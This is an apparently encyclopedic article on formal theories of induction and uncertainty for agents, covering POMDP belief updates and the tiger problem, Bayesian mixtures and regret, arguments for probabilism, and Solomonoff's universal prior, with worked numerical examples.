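# Formal theories of induction and uncertainty for agents in partially observable environments

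## Agents, hidden states and histories

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes actions and receives information in return, such as a robot in an office building or a player at a card table. Its environment is partially observable when that information leaves out something that affects what happens next. The player cannot see the other hands, and the robot's camera shows a corridor that might be on any of several floors. Such an agent has to infer what it cannot see from what it has seen, measure its uncertainty, and act despite it. Formal theories of induction and uncertainty specify mathematically how it should do this.

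Formal theories of induction differ in which hypotheses they allow and how they represent uncertainty. In the most familiar theory, the agent assigns probabilities to a chosen list of hypotheses and updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Ray Solomonoff's theory of the 1960s extends the list to every hypothesis that a computer could run, and Marcus Hutter's idealized agent AIXI chooses its actions on that basis. Other theories replace the single probability distribution with a set of distributions. Infra-Bayesianism, a recent theory of this kind, also allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. All these theories share a few definitions, which are easiest to introduce using a world whose rules the agent already knows.

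### A world with known rules

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot that has a map of its building but sometimes fails to move when it tries to, and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The paper models this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has six parts: a set of states of the world; a set of actions; a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; a reward function R(s, a); a set of observations; and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. If the agent could see the state directly, the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), and the agent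 would need no memory.

A robot needs some memory of its past. If it chose its actions from the latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. It could store its full history of actions and observations, but that record grows at every step. In a POMDP, it can instead keep a more compact belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state s of the world.

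Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and observes o. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state s′:

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a) · Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

The first factor is just the observation function. For the second, the agent runs its old belief through the transition function and adds up all the ways of arriving in s′. The update therefore becomes

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

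The denominator is the same for every s′ and only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

A corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, illustrates the update. Cell 3 is the goal, which the agent would recognize on arrival; the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction, except that a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. The agent initially assigns probability one third to each of cells 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its probabilities for those cells become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It moves east again, still without seeing the goal, and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly confident that it is in cell 4, although all it has observed is the absence of the goal after each move.

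The agent can discard the history because, by the Markov property, the past affects the future only through the present state, and b already contains all the evidence the history provides about that state. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a short proof that two histories leading to the same belief state therefore give identical distributions for all future rewards. The agent doesn't need the history to update its belief either, since the update uses only the old belief, the action and the observation. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) includes both requirements in its definition of a sufficient information state, and credits Karl Johan Åström's 1965 work for the use of belief states in this role. With ten hidden states, the belief remains a list of ten numbers however many steps the agent takes, whereas the raw information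 grows without limit, as *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) stresses.

Planning can then take place over beliefs. The agent always knows its own belief, so the POMDP turns into a fully observable problem whose "states" are belief states and whose reward is the average ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). The best attainable value satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

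V(b) = maxₐ [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

Here b′ is the belief after action a and observation o, and the discount factor γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count less. The best policy is clearly defined, but solving the equation exactly is computationally hard for all but small problems.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that ρ, oddly, seems to reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so its probabilities are the true ones and ρ is the true expected reward. This defence is sound, but it depends entirely on the model being correct.

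### The tiger problem

The standard small example comes from the same paper. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent may also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

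At the start, the agent's belief is 0.5 for each door. Opening either one has an expected value of (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so listening, at −1, is far better. Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the update involves only the observation function, and the belief in "left" rises to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door now has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should still not open it, even though it is probably right about where the tiger is. An agent that kept only the most probable state, and not its probability, would open the door and lose 6.5 on average.

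A second growl on the left raises the belief that the tiger is there to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is then worth about +6.7. A second growl on the right would instead have returned the belief to 0.5. Each growl multiplies or divides the odds by the same factor, 0.85/0.15, so the belief depends only on the difference between the number of growls on the left and the number on the right. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) obtains the 0.85 belief after one growl with a sampling method that also works in problems too large for exact sums. The method takes a set of imagined worlds, half with the tiger on each side, and weights each by the probability of hearing that growl in it.

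With one move left, the agent should open a door rather than listen once its belief p that the tiger is behind the other door exceeds 0.90, where the expected reward for opening, 10p − 100(1 − p), equals the −1 for listening. With two moves left, the optimal policy always listens first, however strong the belief. Opening first would reset the tiger, leaving the agent with too little information to do better than listen on its last move. Listening first and opening afterwards incurs the same −1, but the agent opens with better information.

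Over an unlimited run, the best policy is again simple. The agent listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, then opens the door with fewer growls. It only has to remember the difference between the two counts, but the lead it needs depends on the model. Kaelbling and colleagues also solved a version in which the agent hears correctly only 65% of the time, and there it has to wait for a lead of five. The beliefs and values below follow from the rules of the game.

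| Lead of one side over the other | Belief (hearing right 85%) | Value of opening the other door | Belief (hearing right 65%) | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 0.65 | −28.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 | 0.78 | −14.7 |
| 3 | | | 0.86 | −4.9 |
| 4 | | | 0.92 | +1.5 |
| 5 | | | 0.96 | +5.2 |

With the poorer hearing, a lead of four already makes opening worth more than a single act of listening, but the best long-run policy waits for a lead of five. It gives up immediate reward for information that changes only what the agent believes. The POMDP needs no special rule to produce this behaviour, because it treats actions that gather information the same way as actions that change the world.

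The two halves of the table also show the effect of a wrong model. An agent that takes its hearing to be 85% reliable when it is really 65% reliable will open a door at a lead of two. It correctly calculates from its model that it should gain 6.7 on average, but it will lose 14.7 on average because the model is wrong.

### When the rules are unknown

An agent that does not know the transition and observation functions cannot compute the belief state, because the update formula requires both. It may not even know what the hidden states are. General reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error in environments of almost any kind, therefore starts from the agent's history, which is always available to it. The definitions here follow *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016). *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) still uses nearly the same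 ones.

At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. The history h is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives the next action, or a distribution over actions, for each history. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each possible percept, given the history and the action just taken. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible history, which is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the percepts. Rewards are part of the percept here, so the agent can learn from them, whereas in the planning model they belong to the designer's description of the problem and the agent need not see them.

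The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it can expect from the present history onward:

V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) · E[ rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … ]

The expectation E assumes that π chooses the actions and ν supplies the percepts after h. Without discounting, the sum could be infinite. By convention, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the value in the same range. This convention loses little generality. In the tiger problem, for example, rescaling the rewards −100, −1 and +10 to 0, 0.9 and 1 leaves the best policy unchanged. Discounting also sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than 459 steps away carry less than 1% of the total weight.

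Every POMDP is an environment in this sense. Let b be the belief that the POMDP's own rules assign after history h, and let P(e | s′) be the probability of a percept in the state just reached. Then

ν(e | h, a) = Σₛ′ P(e | s′) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

This is the denominator of the belief update, written for whole percepts. Summing over the hidden states removes them from the description. The tiger problem can then be described by the probability of each percept given the history and the next action, without mentioning a tiger or what is behind the doors. For example, after one growl on the left, listening again produces another growl on the left with probability 0.745.

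Leike points out that, conversely, any environment can be turned into a POMDP by treating each history as a state. The resulting POMDP has infinitely many states, and its "belief" is the history itself, so the translation doesn't shorten anything. In some environments, the history can't be shortened much. For example, an environment might give a reward at step t only if the agent repeats its action from step t/2. At step 1,000, every action since step 500 still matters, and at step 2,000, every action since step 1,000 does. The number of actions to remember keeps growing, so no finite set of hidden states is enough. In general, the next percept may depend on anything in the history, so only the full history is guaranteed to be a sufficient summary.

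The definition excludes environments that respond to the agent's policy in any way other than through its actions. Leike calls this the dualistic model, in which agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through actions and percepts. The model is accurate for a program that plays chess. He adds that it often fails for agents in the real world, because the environment contains them and carries out their computations.

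### Mixtures, realizability and regret

An agent that does not know its environment can still list candidates. Call the list M, the hypothesis class, and give each environment ν in it a positive prior weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to one. The Bayesian mixture ξ predicts by weighted average. For any sequence of actions, the probability that it gives to a sequence of percepts is

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions)

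with the sum over all ν in M. Conditioning ξ on the history performs Bayes' rule without further instruction: each candidate's weight rises or falls according to how well it predicted the percepts, compared with the average of them all.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a slot machine as one of its test cases and notes that the whole history reduces to two numbers, the pulls made and the rewards obtained, because the order does not matter. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that the machine pays 70% of the time and that it pays 30% of the time. It pulls three times and wins twice. Any particular order of two wins and one loss has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 under the first hypothesis and 0.063 under the second. The weights therefore become 0.7 and 0.3, and the mixture's probability of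 a win on the next pull is 0.58.

A mixture of environments is also an environment, since it assigns a probability to the next percept after every history. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a single symbol for both, so "environment" can mean the agent's beliefs as well as an external world. Mixtures appeal to Bayesians because an agent that does not know the true environment can still plan in the mixture ξ, which it does know, exactly as it would in a world with known rules. The policy with the highest value in ξ is the Bayes-optimal policy, and any policy's value in ξ is the average of its values in the candidate environments under their current weights.

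Realizability is the assumption that the true environment, usually written μ, is on the list. If the slot machine actually pays half the time, the assumption fails, and no amount of evidence will lead the agent to a hypothesis it never considered. The assumption is strong for a list of two, but Leike, who adopts it throughout his thesis, regards it as weak for a large class, such as the class of all computable environments.

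Unlike Bayes-optimality, which depends on the agent's own beliefs, regret measures how well a policy does in the actual environment. The regret of policy π in environment μ over m steps is the expected total undiscounted reward of the best policy for μ minus that of π. An agent makes mistakes while it learns, so some regret is unavoidable. The usual requirement is that regret grow more slowly than m, so that average regret per step tends to zero. Leike calls a class of environments learnable if a single algorithm meets this requirement in all of them.

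*Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) tested a variant of the tiger problem in which opening a door ends the game and an agent that dies in one game starts the next alive. The agent had to learn one unknown parameter of the model over many games. In all three instances tested, its regret clearly grew more slowly than the number of games.

An environment need not let the agent recover from a mistake. Leike uses an example from Hutter with two candidate environments and two actions, α and β. In the first environment, α leads to a reward of 0 forever and β to a reward of 1 forever. In the second, these rewards are swapped. The agent's first action determines all its later rewards, and it has no evidence beforehand about which action is better. If it picks α, its regret after m steps is m in the first environment and 0 in the second; if it picks β, the reverse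 holds. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected regret of m/2 in both. Since no policy has sublinear regret in both environments, even this class of two is not learnable, although realizability holds and the agent can identify the true environment after one step.

The case also shows that an agent can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. An agent that gives 90% of its prior weight to the environment where β is right will choose β, which is a good choice given its prior. If the other environment is the true one, the agent suffers the greatest regret possible. Guarantees of low regret therefore need some assumption that rules out traps. Leike's assumption, which he calls recoverability, is roughly that an agent that acts badly up to step t and then switches to the best policy loses less and less from its bad start as t grows.

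### What the agent may be unsure of

So far, "uncertainty" has meant two different things. In the tiger problem with known hearing accuracy, the agent is unsure of the hidden state. It knows exactly how the growls relate to the tiger, and this knowledge and the starting probabilities determine its belief after each growl. With the slot machine, the agent is unsure of the model, the rule that produces its percepts. The problem doesn't determine how to weight the 70% and 30% hypotheses, or even which hypotheses to consider.

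A Bayesian agent can treat the two conditions alike by regarding the identity of the true environment as one more hidden state, one that never changes. A mixture of several POMDPs then becomes a single larger POMDP, with no formal loss. But someone has to supply the larger problem with a starting belief over environments. The resetting rule of the tiger game gives a reason for the starting belief of 0.5, but there is no comparable rule for assigning probabilities to all the possible worlds the agent might inhabit.

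Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, an agent assigns no single probability to an outcome. Suppose that the host of the game chooses where to put the tiger, and the agent knows nothing about the host's habits. The agent may decline to assign a probability of 0.5 to each door. Then, before it listens, opening the left-hand door has no single expected value, only a range from −100 to +10, and the rule "maximize expected reward" no longer picks out an action. The agent needs another way to represent its belief, such as a set of probability distributions (a credal set), and another decision rule, such as choosing the action with the least bad worst case, which here is listening.

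One disagreement among the theories is whether an agent should ever leave a probability blank in this way. A strict Bayesian holds that it should not, and must explain where the prior comes from, while someone who allows blanks must explain how the agent learns and decides without those numbers. Both must say what an agent should believe when it does not know the rules of its world, and how it should act on that belief.

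## Belief as a single probability distribution

A strict Bayesian who knows nothing about the tiger host's habits still assigns a numerical degree of belief to each door. Two rules constrain these numbers without determining their starting values. At any one time, the agent's degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms: each lies between 0 and 1, a tautology gets 1, and if A and B cannot both be true, the degree of belief in "A or B" is the sum of the degrees of belief in A and in B. When the agent learns E, it should conditionalise, so that its new degree of belief in A equals its old degree of belief in A given E.

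Three well-known arguments for the probability axioms start from betting, plausible reasoning and preference, respectively. They share few premises, so a critic who finds a fault in one must still answer the others.

### Bets that lose for certain

The betting argument goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", which mentions it only in passing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reconstructs it from three premises. First, an agent with degree of belief q in a proposition should be willing to buy or sell, for q dollars, a bet that pays one dollar if the proposition is true. Second, if the agent's degrees of belief violate the probability axioms, some set of these bets loses the agent money however things turn out (gamblers call such a set a Dutch book). Third, it is irrational to be open to a sure loss.

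The middle premise is a theorem. Suppose an agent believes to degree 0.51 that the tiger is on the left and to degree 0.51 that it is on the right (the numbers come from a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayesian epistemology). A bookie sells the agent a one-dollar bet on each side. The agent pays $1.02, collects $1.00 wherever the tiger is, and loses two cents. If both degrees were 0.49, the bookie would instead buy both bets for $0.98, and the agent would again lose two cents. Obeying the axioms might still offer no protection without the converse, which Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955. If the agent's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee a loss.

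Critics mostly accept the theorem but reject the premises that link belief to betting and sure loss to irrationality. They object that an agent can refuse to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that an incoherent agent is equally open to a sure gain, since a friendly bookie could reverse every bet. Defenders reply that the money only illustrates a fault in the agent's evaluations, because the agent judges each bet fair when the bets cannot all be fair together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts a version of this reply, but only under idealizing assumptions that tie degrees of belief to the value of bets.

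The first premise also assumes the agent has a single price for each bet. An agent might pay up to 40 cents for a one-dollar bet on the left-hand door and sell one for no less than 60 cents, and have the same prices for the right-hand door. No bookie can make a Dutch book against it, because every bet it accepts is fair or favourable if the probability is 0.5. The argument is therefore more convincing against inconsistent prices than against a gap between buying and selling prices.

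### Plausibility and preference

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox derived the rules of probability without mentioning bets. He assumed that the plausibility of a proposition, given some information, is a single real number. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A, and that these dependences are smooth. Because one can build up "A and B and C" in two different orders, the function that combines plausibilities must give the same result both ways. This forces the function to be multiplication, after a change of scale. The premise about "not A" then yields the addition rule. An agent that satisfies Cox's premises is therefore using probabilities, perhaps on another scale, such as odds.

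Critics most often reject the premise that a single number can represent plausibility. Others reject the premise about negation, since an agent with no evidence about the host might find little support for "left" and just as little for "right". In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern also constructed a counterexample to the theorem with finitely many propositions. The theorem therefore has to assume enough propositions for their plausibilities to fill the scale densely, which is an odd requirement for rational belief about two doors.

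Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives probabilities from an agent's choices among acts. Savage defines an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. The agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive, and it obeys the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes whenever an event E does not occur, the choice between them depends only on their outcomes when E occurs. Further axioms require that the value of an outcome not depend on the state in which it occurs, that the choice of which event to bet on not depend on the size of the prize, and that the agent can divide the states into events as improbable as it likes. Savage proved that such an agent acts as if it maximized expected utility, with a single probability distribution over states and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and its unit.

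The ranking determines the probabilities. If the agent would rather win a prize when the tiger is on the left than when a coin lands heads, it treats the first event as more probable. Comparisons with the outcomes of longer and longer sequences of coin tosses then narrow the probability to a single number.

Critics of Savage usually reject either the requirement that an agent rank all options or the sure-thing principle, which many people violate in Daniel Ellsberg's experiments with urns of unknown composition. Savage also needs the assumption that an outcome has the same value in every state. Without it, choices alone may not separate belief from desire, because someone who values an umbrella more in the rain may choose exactly like someone who thinks rain more likely.

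All three arguments assume completeness, in the form of one price for each bet, one number for each proposition, or a ranking of every pair of acts. They make a strong case that an agent with precise degrees of belief should make them probabilities, but they give an agent that declines to have precise degrees of belief much less reason to adopt them.

### Why conditionalise?

The axioms constrain beliefs held at one time, so the rule for learning needs a separate argument. David Lewis devised one that uses bets placed at different times, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. In the tiger problem, the agent gives each door a probability of 0.5 before listening, and its beliefs imply a probability of 0.85 for "left" given a growl on the left. Suppose it plans to raise its probability for "left" only to 0.75 if it hears that growl, and the bookie knows this.

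The bookie first sells the agent three bets at the agent's own prices. The first pays $1 if the growl and the tiger are both on the left, and costs $0.425. The second pays $0.85 if the growl is on the right, and costs $0.425. The third pays $0.10 if the growl is on the left, and costs $0.05. The agent has now paid $0.90. If the growl comes from the right, the agent collects $0.85. If it comes from the left, the agent collects $0.10 and the bookie buys back the $1 bet at the agent's new price of $0.75, for a total of $0.85. Either way, the agent loses $0.05.

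The objections to the simpler betting argument also apply here, and the bookie must also know the agent's plan in advance. The example still shows a conflict between the agent's present beliefs and how it plans to revise them.

### Learning from repeated outcomes

In the slot-machine example, the agent considered only two payout rates, 70% and 30%. Suppose it instead spreads its prior evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. Its prior probability for n wins in a row is then the average of pⁿ over all rates p, which is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the probability of n + 1 straight wins by that of n gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) for another win. The same calculation for s wins in n pulls gives Laplace's rule of succession:

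Pr(win next) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Before any pulls, the probability that the next pull wins is 1/2. After two wins in three pulls it is 0.6, close to the 0.58 that the agent with two hypotheses reached. Ten wins out of ten give 0.92, and a hundred out of a hundred give 0.99. After those hundred wins, the agent still gives a probability of only 101/201, or about 1/2, that the next hundred pulls will all be wins. The probability of an unbroken run of wins falls towards zero as the run gets longer, so the agent never becomes at all confident that the machine always pays.

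Laplace's derivation supposes that the machine has a fixed but unknown payout rate. Bruno de Finetti, who thought that probabilities exist only as degrees of belief, found a way to do without this. Call a sequence of outcomes exchangeable, for a given agent, if the agent's probability for any finite string of wins and losses depends only on how many there are of each and not on their order. De Finetti proved that an agent which regards an unlimited sequence of wins and losses as exchangeable must have probabilities of the form

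Pr(a particular string with s wins in n pulls) = ∫ pˢ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dF(p)

for some distribution F on the numbers from 0 to 1. Such an agent predicts exactly as if there were a fixed payout rate p and F were its prior over it. Laplace's rule is the case in which F is uniform.

So a judgement about symmetry can replace a hypothesis about hidden machinery. Huttegger (2017), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning*, calls consistency and symmetry the two pillars of Bayesian learning. If the machine alternates between wins and losses, an agent that uses Laplace's rule still assigns probability 1/2 to a win after a hundred pulls, because the rule ignores the order of outcomes. Under partial exchangeability, de Finetti's weaker form of symmetry, the agent can keep separate counts for pulls that follow a win and pulls that follow a loss. After a hundred alternating pulls that began with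 a win, the latest outcome is a loss, and a win followed each of the 49 earlier losses. Laplace's rule applied to that count gives a probability of 50/51, or about 0.98, that the next pull wins.

### How much error a mixture can make

For a countable hypothesis class there is a guarantee that needs no symmetry at all. A Bayesian mixture ξ is a sum of terms w(ν) · ν(x), none of which is negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them. For every hypothesis μ in the class, with prior weight w, and every finite sequence x,

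ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x)

Mathematicians call this property dominance. Taking logarithms gives

ln μ(x) − ln ξ(x) ≤ ln(1/w)

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, interprets the left-hand side as a difference in accumulated loss. If a predictor's loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the outcome, its total loss on x is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave all of x. On any sequence, the mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most ln(1/w), whether or not the hypothesis is true. With the slot machine's two hypotheses, the limit is ln 2, or 0.69. After two wins and a loss, the mixture's total loss exceeds the better hypothesis's by ln(0.147/0.105), or 0.34.

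Now suppose that μ is true, and average over the sequences that μ generates. The expected excess loss at each step is the relative entropy between the two predictions, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is always at least as large as the squared error, that is, the squared difference between the probabilities that μ and ξ give to each possible next percept, summed over those percepts. Adding up all the steps gives

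Σₜ E[ Σₑ ( μ(e | h) − ξ(e | h) )² ] ≤ ln(1/w)

where h is the history before step t. If the agent also acts, the same bound holds for its predictions of what follows the actions that it takes.

With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the total expected squared error is at most ln 1,000, about 6.9, over all time. If there are only two possible percepts, a prediction that is off by 0.1 for each has a squared error of 0.02, so the expected number of steps with an error that large is at most 345, however long the agent runs. A million equally weighted hypotheses raise the bound on total expected squared error only to 13.8.

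This is probably the best practical argument for Bayesian mixtures, because it guarantees accuracy, while the betting argument guarantees only consistency. But if the class omits the true environment, the bound on squared error no longer holds, although the comparison of losses does. An infinite class also cannot have equal weights, since they would add up to zero or infinity, so the agent has to favour some hypotheses over others. The universal prior is one proposal for choosing the weights.

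### When opinions merge

If two agents start from different priors and see the same evidence, will they come to agree? David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave the classic answer in 1962. Their condition is absolute continuity: a distribution P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event to which Q gives probability zero also has probability zero under P. Their theorem is that, in this case, with P-probability one,

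sup_D | P(D | x₁…xₜ) − Q(D | x₁…xₜ) | → 0 as t → ∞

The supremum runs over all events D, including ones that depend on the whole infinite future. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) applies the theorem to two agents who agree about which events have probability zero. As they watch the same data, they come to assign similar probabilities to every future event. Dominance guarantees absolute continuity, so a Bayesian mixture merges with each hypothesis in its class if that hypothesis is true. Unlike the error bound, the theorem gives no limit on how long merging takes.

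Even simple priors can violate absolute continuity. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin is fair and another spreads its prior evenly over all possible biases. The event "the long-run frequency of heads is exactly one half" has probability one for the first agent and zero for the second, and no finite number of tosses will change either probability. If the coin is fair, the two agents will still come to agree about the next toss. Probability theorists call this narrower kind of agreement weak merging.

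The theorem also requires countable additivity, the extension of the addition axiom to infinitely many exclusive events. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that merging can fail without it. De Finetti and Savage, both in the subjective tradition, refused to make countable additivity a requirement of rationality because an agent who accepts it cannot treat infinitely many possibilities as equally likely. So in their version of Bayesianism, evidence is not guaranteed to bring two coherent agents' opinions together, even if the agents satisfy absolute continuity.

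Bayesians often cite merging when critics complain that priors are arbitrary. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) defends this reply on the ground that agreement between inquirers is arguably the best available substitute for objectivity. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) is more sceptical. Absolute continuity is a substantive assumption about the world, so the theorem produces agreement only among agents who already agree about a good deal. The fair-coin case supports this objection, since both priors look reasonable.

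### Justification relative to a prior

An agent can have a coherent, exchangeable prior that models every pull of the slot machine as an independent toss of a fair coin. Even if the agent conditionalises faithfully, after a hundred straight wins it still gives the next win a probability of 0.5. None of the arguments from betting, plausibility or preference counts against this agent, but most people would say it has failed to learn.

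Many Bayesians accept the consequence. Sterkenburg calls their position the Bayesian establishment view and traces it through Huttegger back to Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage. On this view, the prior expresses the agent's inductive assumptions, which no one can justify absolutely, so inductive inference is justified only relative to them. Colin Howson's *Hume's Problem* (2000) defends a version of this view by comparison with deduction. A valid argument remains valid when its premises are unproved, and on Howson's account conditionalisation likewise takes an agent soundly from its prior to its new beliefs, wherever the prior came from.

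De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, argues that Howson cannot justify the rule of conditionalisation without also justifying the prior, which he had set out to avoid. The rule can be read in two ways. On the wide-scope reading, an agent ought not to combine a given prior with the wrong posterior. Lewis's betting argument supports this reading, but it does not tell an agent what to believe now, because the agent could also comply by giving up the prior. Howson needs the narrow-scope reading, on which an agent that has a certain prior ought to adopt the matching posterior. But conditionalising means keeping as much of the old beliefs as the new evidence permits, and de Canson sees no reason for an agent to stay that close to a prior that is a mere prejudice it has no reason to hold.

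The objection seems right against anyone who offers conditionalisation as a complete answer to Hume's question of what entitles us to draw conclusions about the unobserved. It is weaker against a Bayesian who claims only that certain conclusions follow from certain assumptions. That claim is compatible with the wide-scope reading and was never meant to persuade someone who rejects the assumptions. According to de Canson, Howson's followers must either find a justification for priors or give up conditionalisation as the logic of induction. Ramsey himself took the second option and proposed judging habits of inference by how often they lead to true beliefs.

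## Solomonoff induction: a prior over all computable hypotheses

An agent with infinitely many hypotheses cannot weight them equally, so it must favour some over others. Ray Solomonoff proposed giving more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can express. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) describes four models of prediction but contains few rigorous results. In one of the models, the prior probability of a sequence of symbols depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. Andrey Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin gave the theory a rigorous form around 1970.

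The theory covers only prediction. The agent receives percepts as a sequence of bits, takes no actions, and at each step assigns probabilities to the next bit.

### A computer fed random bits

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine can run the program of any other. Solomonoff induction uses a universal machine U that reads input bits one at a time and writes output bits one at a time, without ever erasing any output. Suppose that a fair coin supplies the input. The universal prior M(x), also known as algorithmic probability, is the probability that the output begins with the string x. (From here on, M stands for this prior and not for a hypothesis class.) In symbols,

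M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum runs over the programs p that make U write a string beginning with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. It includes only minimal programs, which would no longer produce all of x without their last bit. Coin flips produce a given 10-bit program with probability 1/1,024 and a given 20-bit program with probability about one in a million, so strings with short programs are much more probable.

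*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives the same formula without coin flips. Suppose an agent knows only that some program of at most ℓ bits generates its percepts, and it treats all 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits as equally likely. If a program p needs only |p| of those bits to produce x, the remaining ℓ − |p| bits can be filled in 2^(ℓ−|p|) ways, so p receives 2^(−|p|) of the total probability, which is larger for shorter programs.

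### A toy machine

A machine with only three kinds of program, far too simple to be universal, is enough to show the effect:

- If the first input bit is 0, the machine copies the rest of its input to the output.
- If the input begins with 10, the machine reads one more bit and writes that bit for ever.
- If the input begins with 11, the machine reads one more bit, writes it eight times, and then runs on without writing anything more.

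The copying program can produce both the regular string 00000000 and the irregular string 01101000, and needs nine input bits for each. The other two kinds of program can produce only the regular string, and need three bits.

| Kind of program | Contribution to 00000000 | Contribution to 01101000 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | 1/512 | 1/512 |
| Repeat a bit for ever | 1/8 | 0 |
| Repeat a bit eight times | 1/8 | 0 |
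| Total | 129/512, about 0.25 | 1/512, about 0.002 |

A fair coin would give each string a probability of 1/256. On the toy machine, the regular string is 129 times as probable as the irregular one. After the irregular string, the machine gives each possible next bit a probability of one half, because only the copying program is consistent with that string.

A universal machine has programs for every computable pattern, including ones people would find hard to spot. For example, a short program prints the binary digits of π, so M eventually predicts them well even though they look irregular.

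### Complexity, and the same prior as a mixture

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate it with two numbers of a thousand digits. The phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" fully describes the first in about 25 characters, while the second is random, and a typical random number has no complete description much shorter than its digits.

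In the version known as prefix complexity, no program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where each program ends. This restriction has a useful consequence, the Kraft inequality: the values 2^(−K), added up over all objects, come to at most one. They can therefore serve as prior weights. For a hypothesis ν about the source of the percepts, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies its probabilities, and the resulting mixture is

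ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

The hypotheses in the sum are the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which include every computable probability distribution. This mixture and M agree up to a constant factor.

The agreement holds even though each program is deterministic and many of the hypotheses are not, because the opening bits of the input select a hypothesis and the later bits supply the chance events. In the toy machine, an opening 0 selects a fair coin, with weight 1/2. An opening 10 selects the hypothesis that all bits are the same, with weight 1/4, and the next input bit determines which bit that is. On a universal machine, the opening bits can describe any hypothesis in the class, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the rest of the random input determines the tosses.

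### Why some probability goes missing

The toy machine's third kind of program stops writing after eight bits. Universal machines have many such programs, and no algorithm can always distinguish them from programs that keep writing forever. A program that has written nothing for a million steps may still write a bit on the next. For example, a program that writes a bit whenever it finds a larger pair of twin primes (primes that differ by two) will keep writing forever only if there are infinitely many such pairs.

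When a program stops after writing x, it contributes to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1). M is therefore a semimeasure, a function ν that satisfies only the inequalities

ν(empty string) ≤ 1 and ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x)

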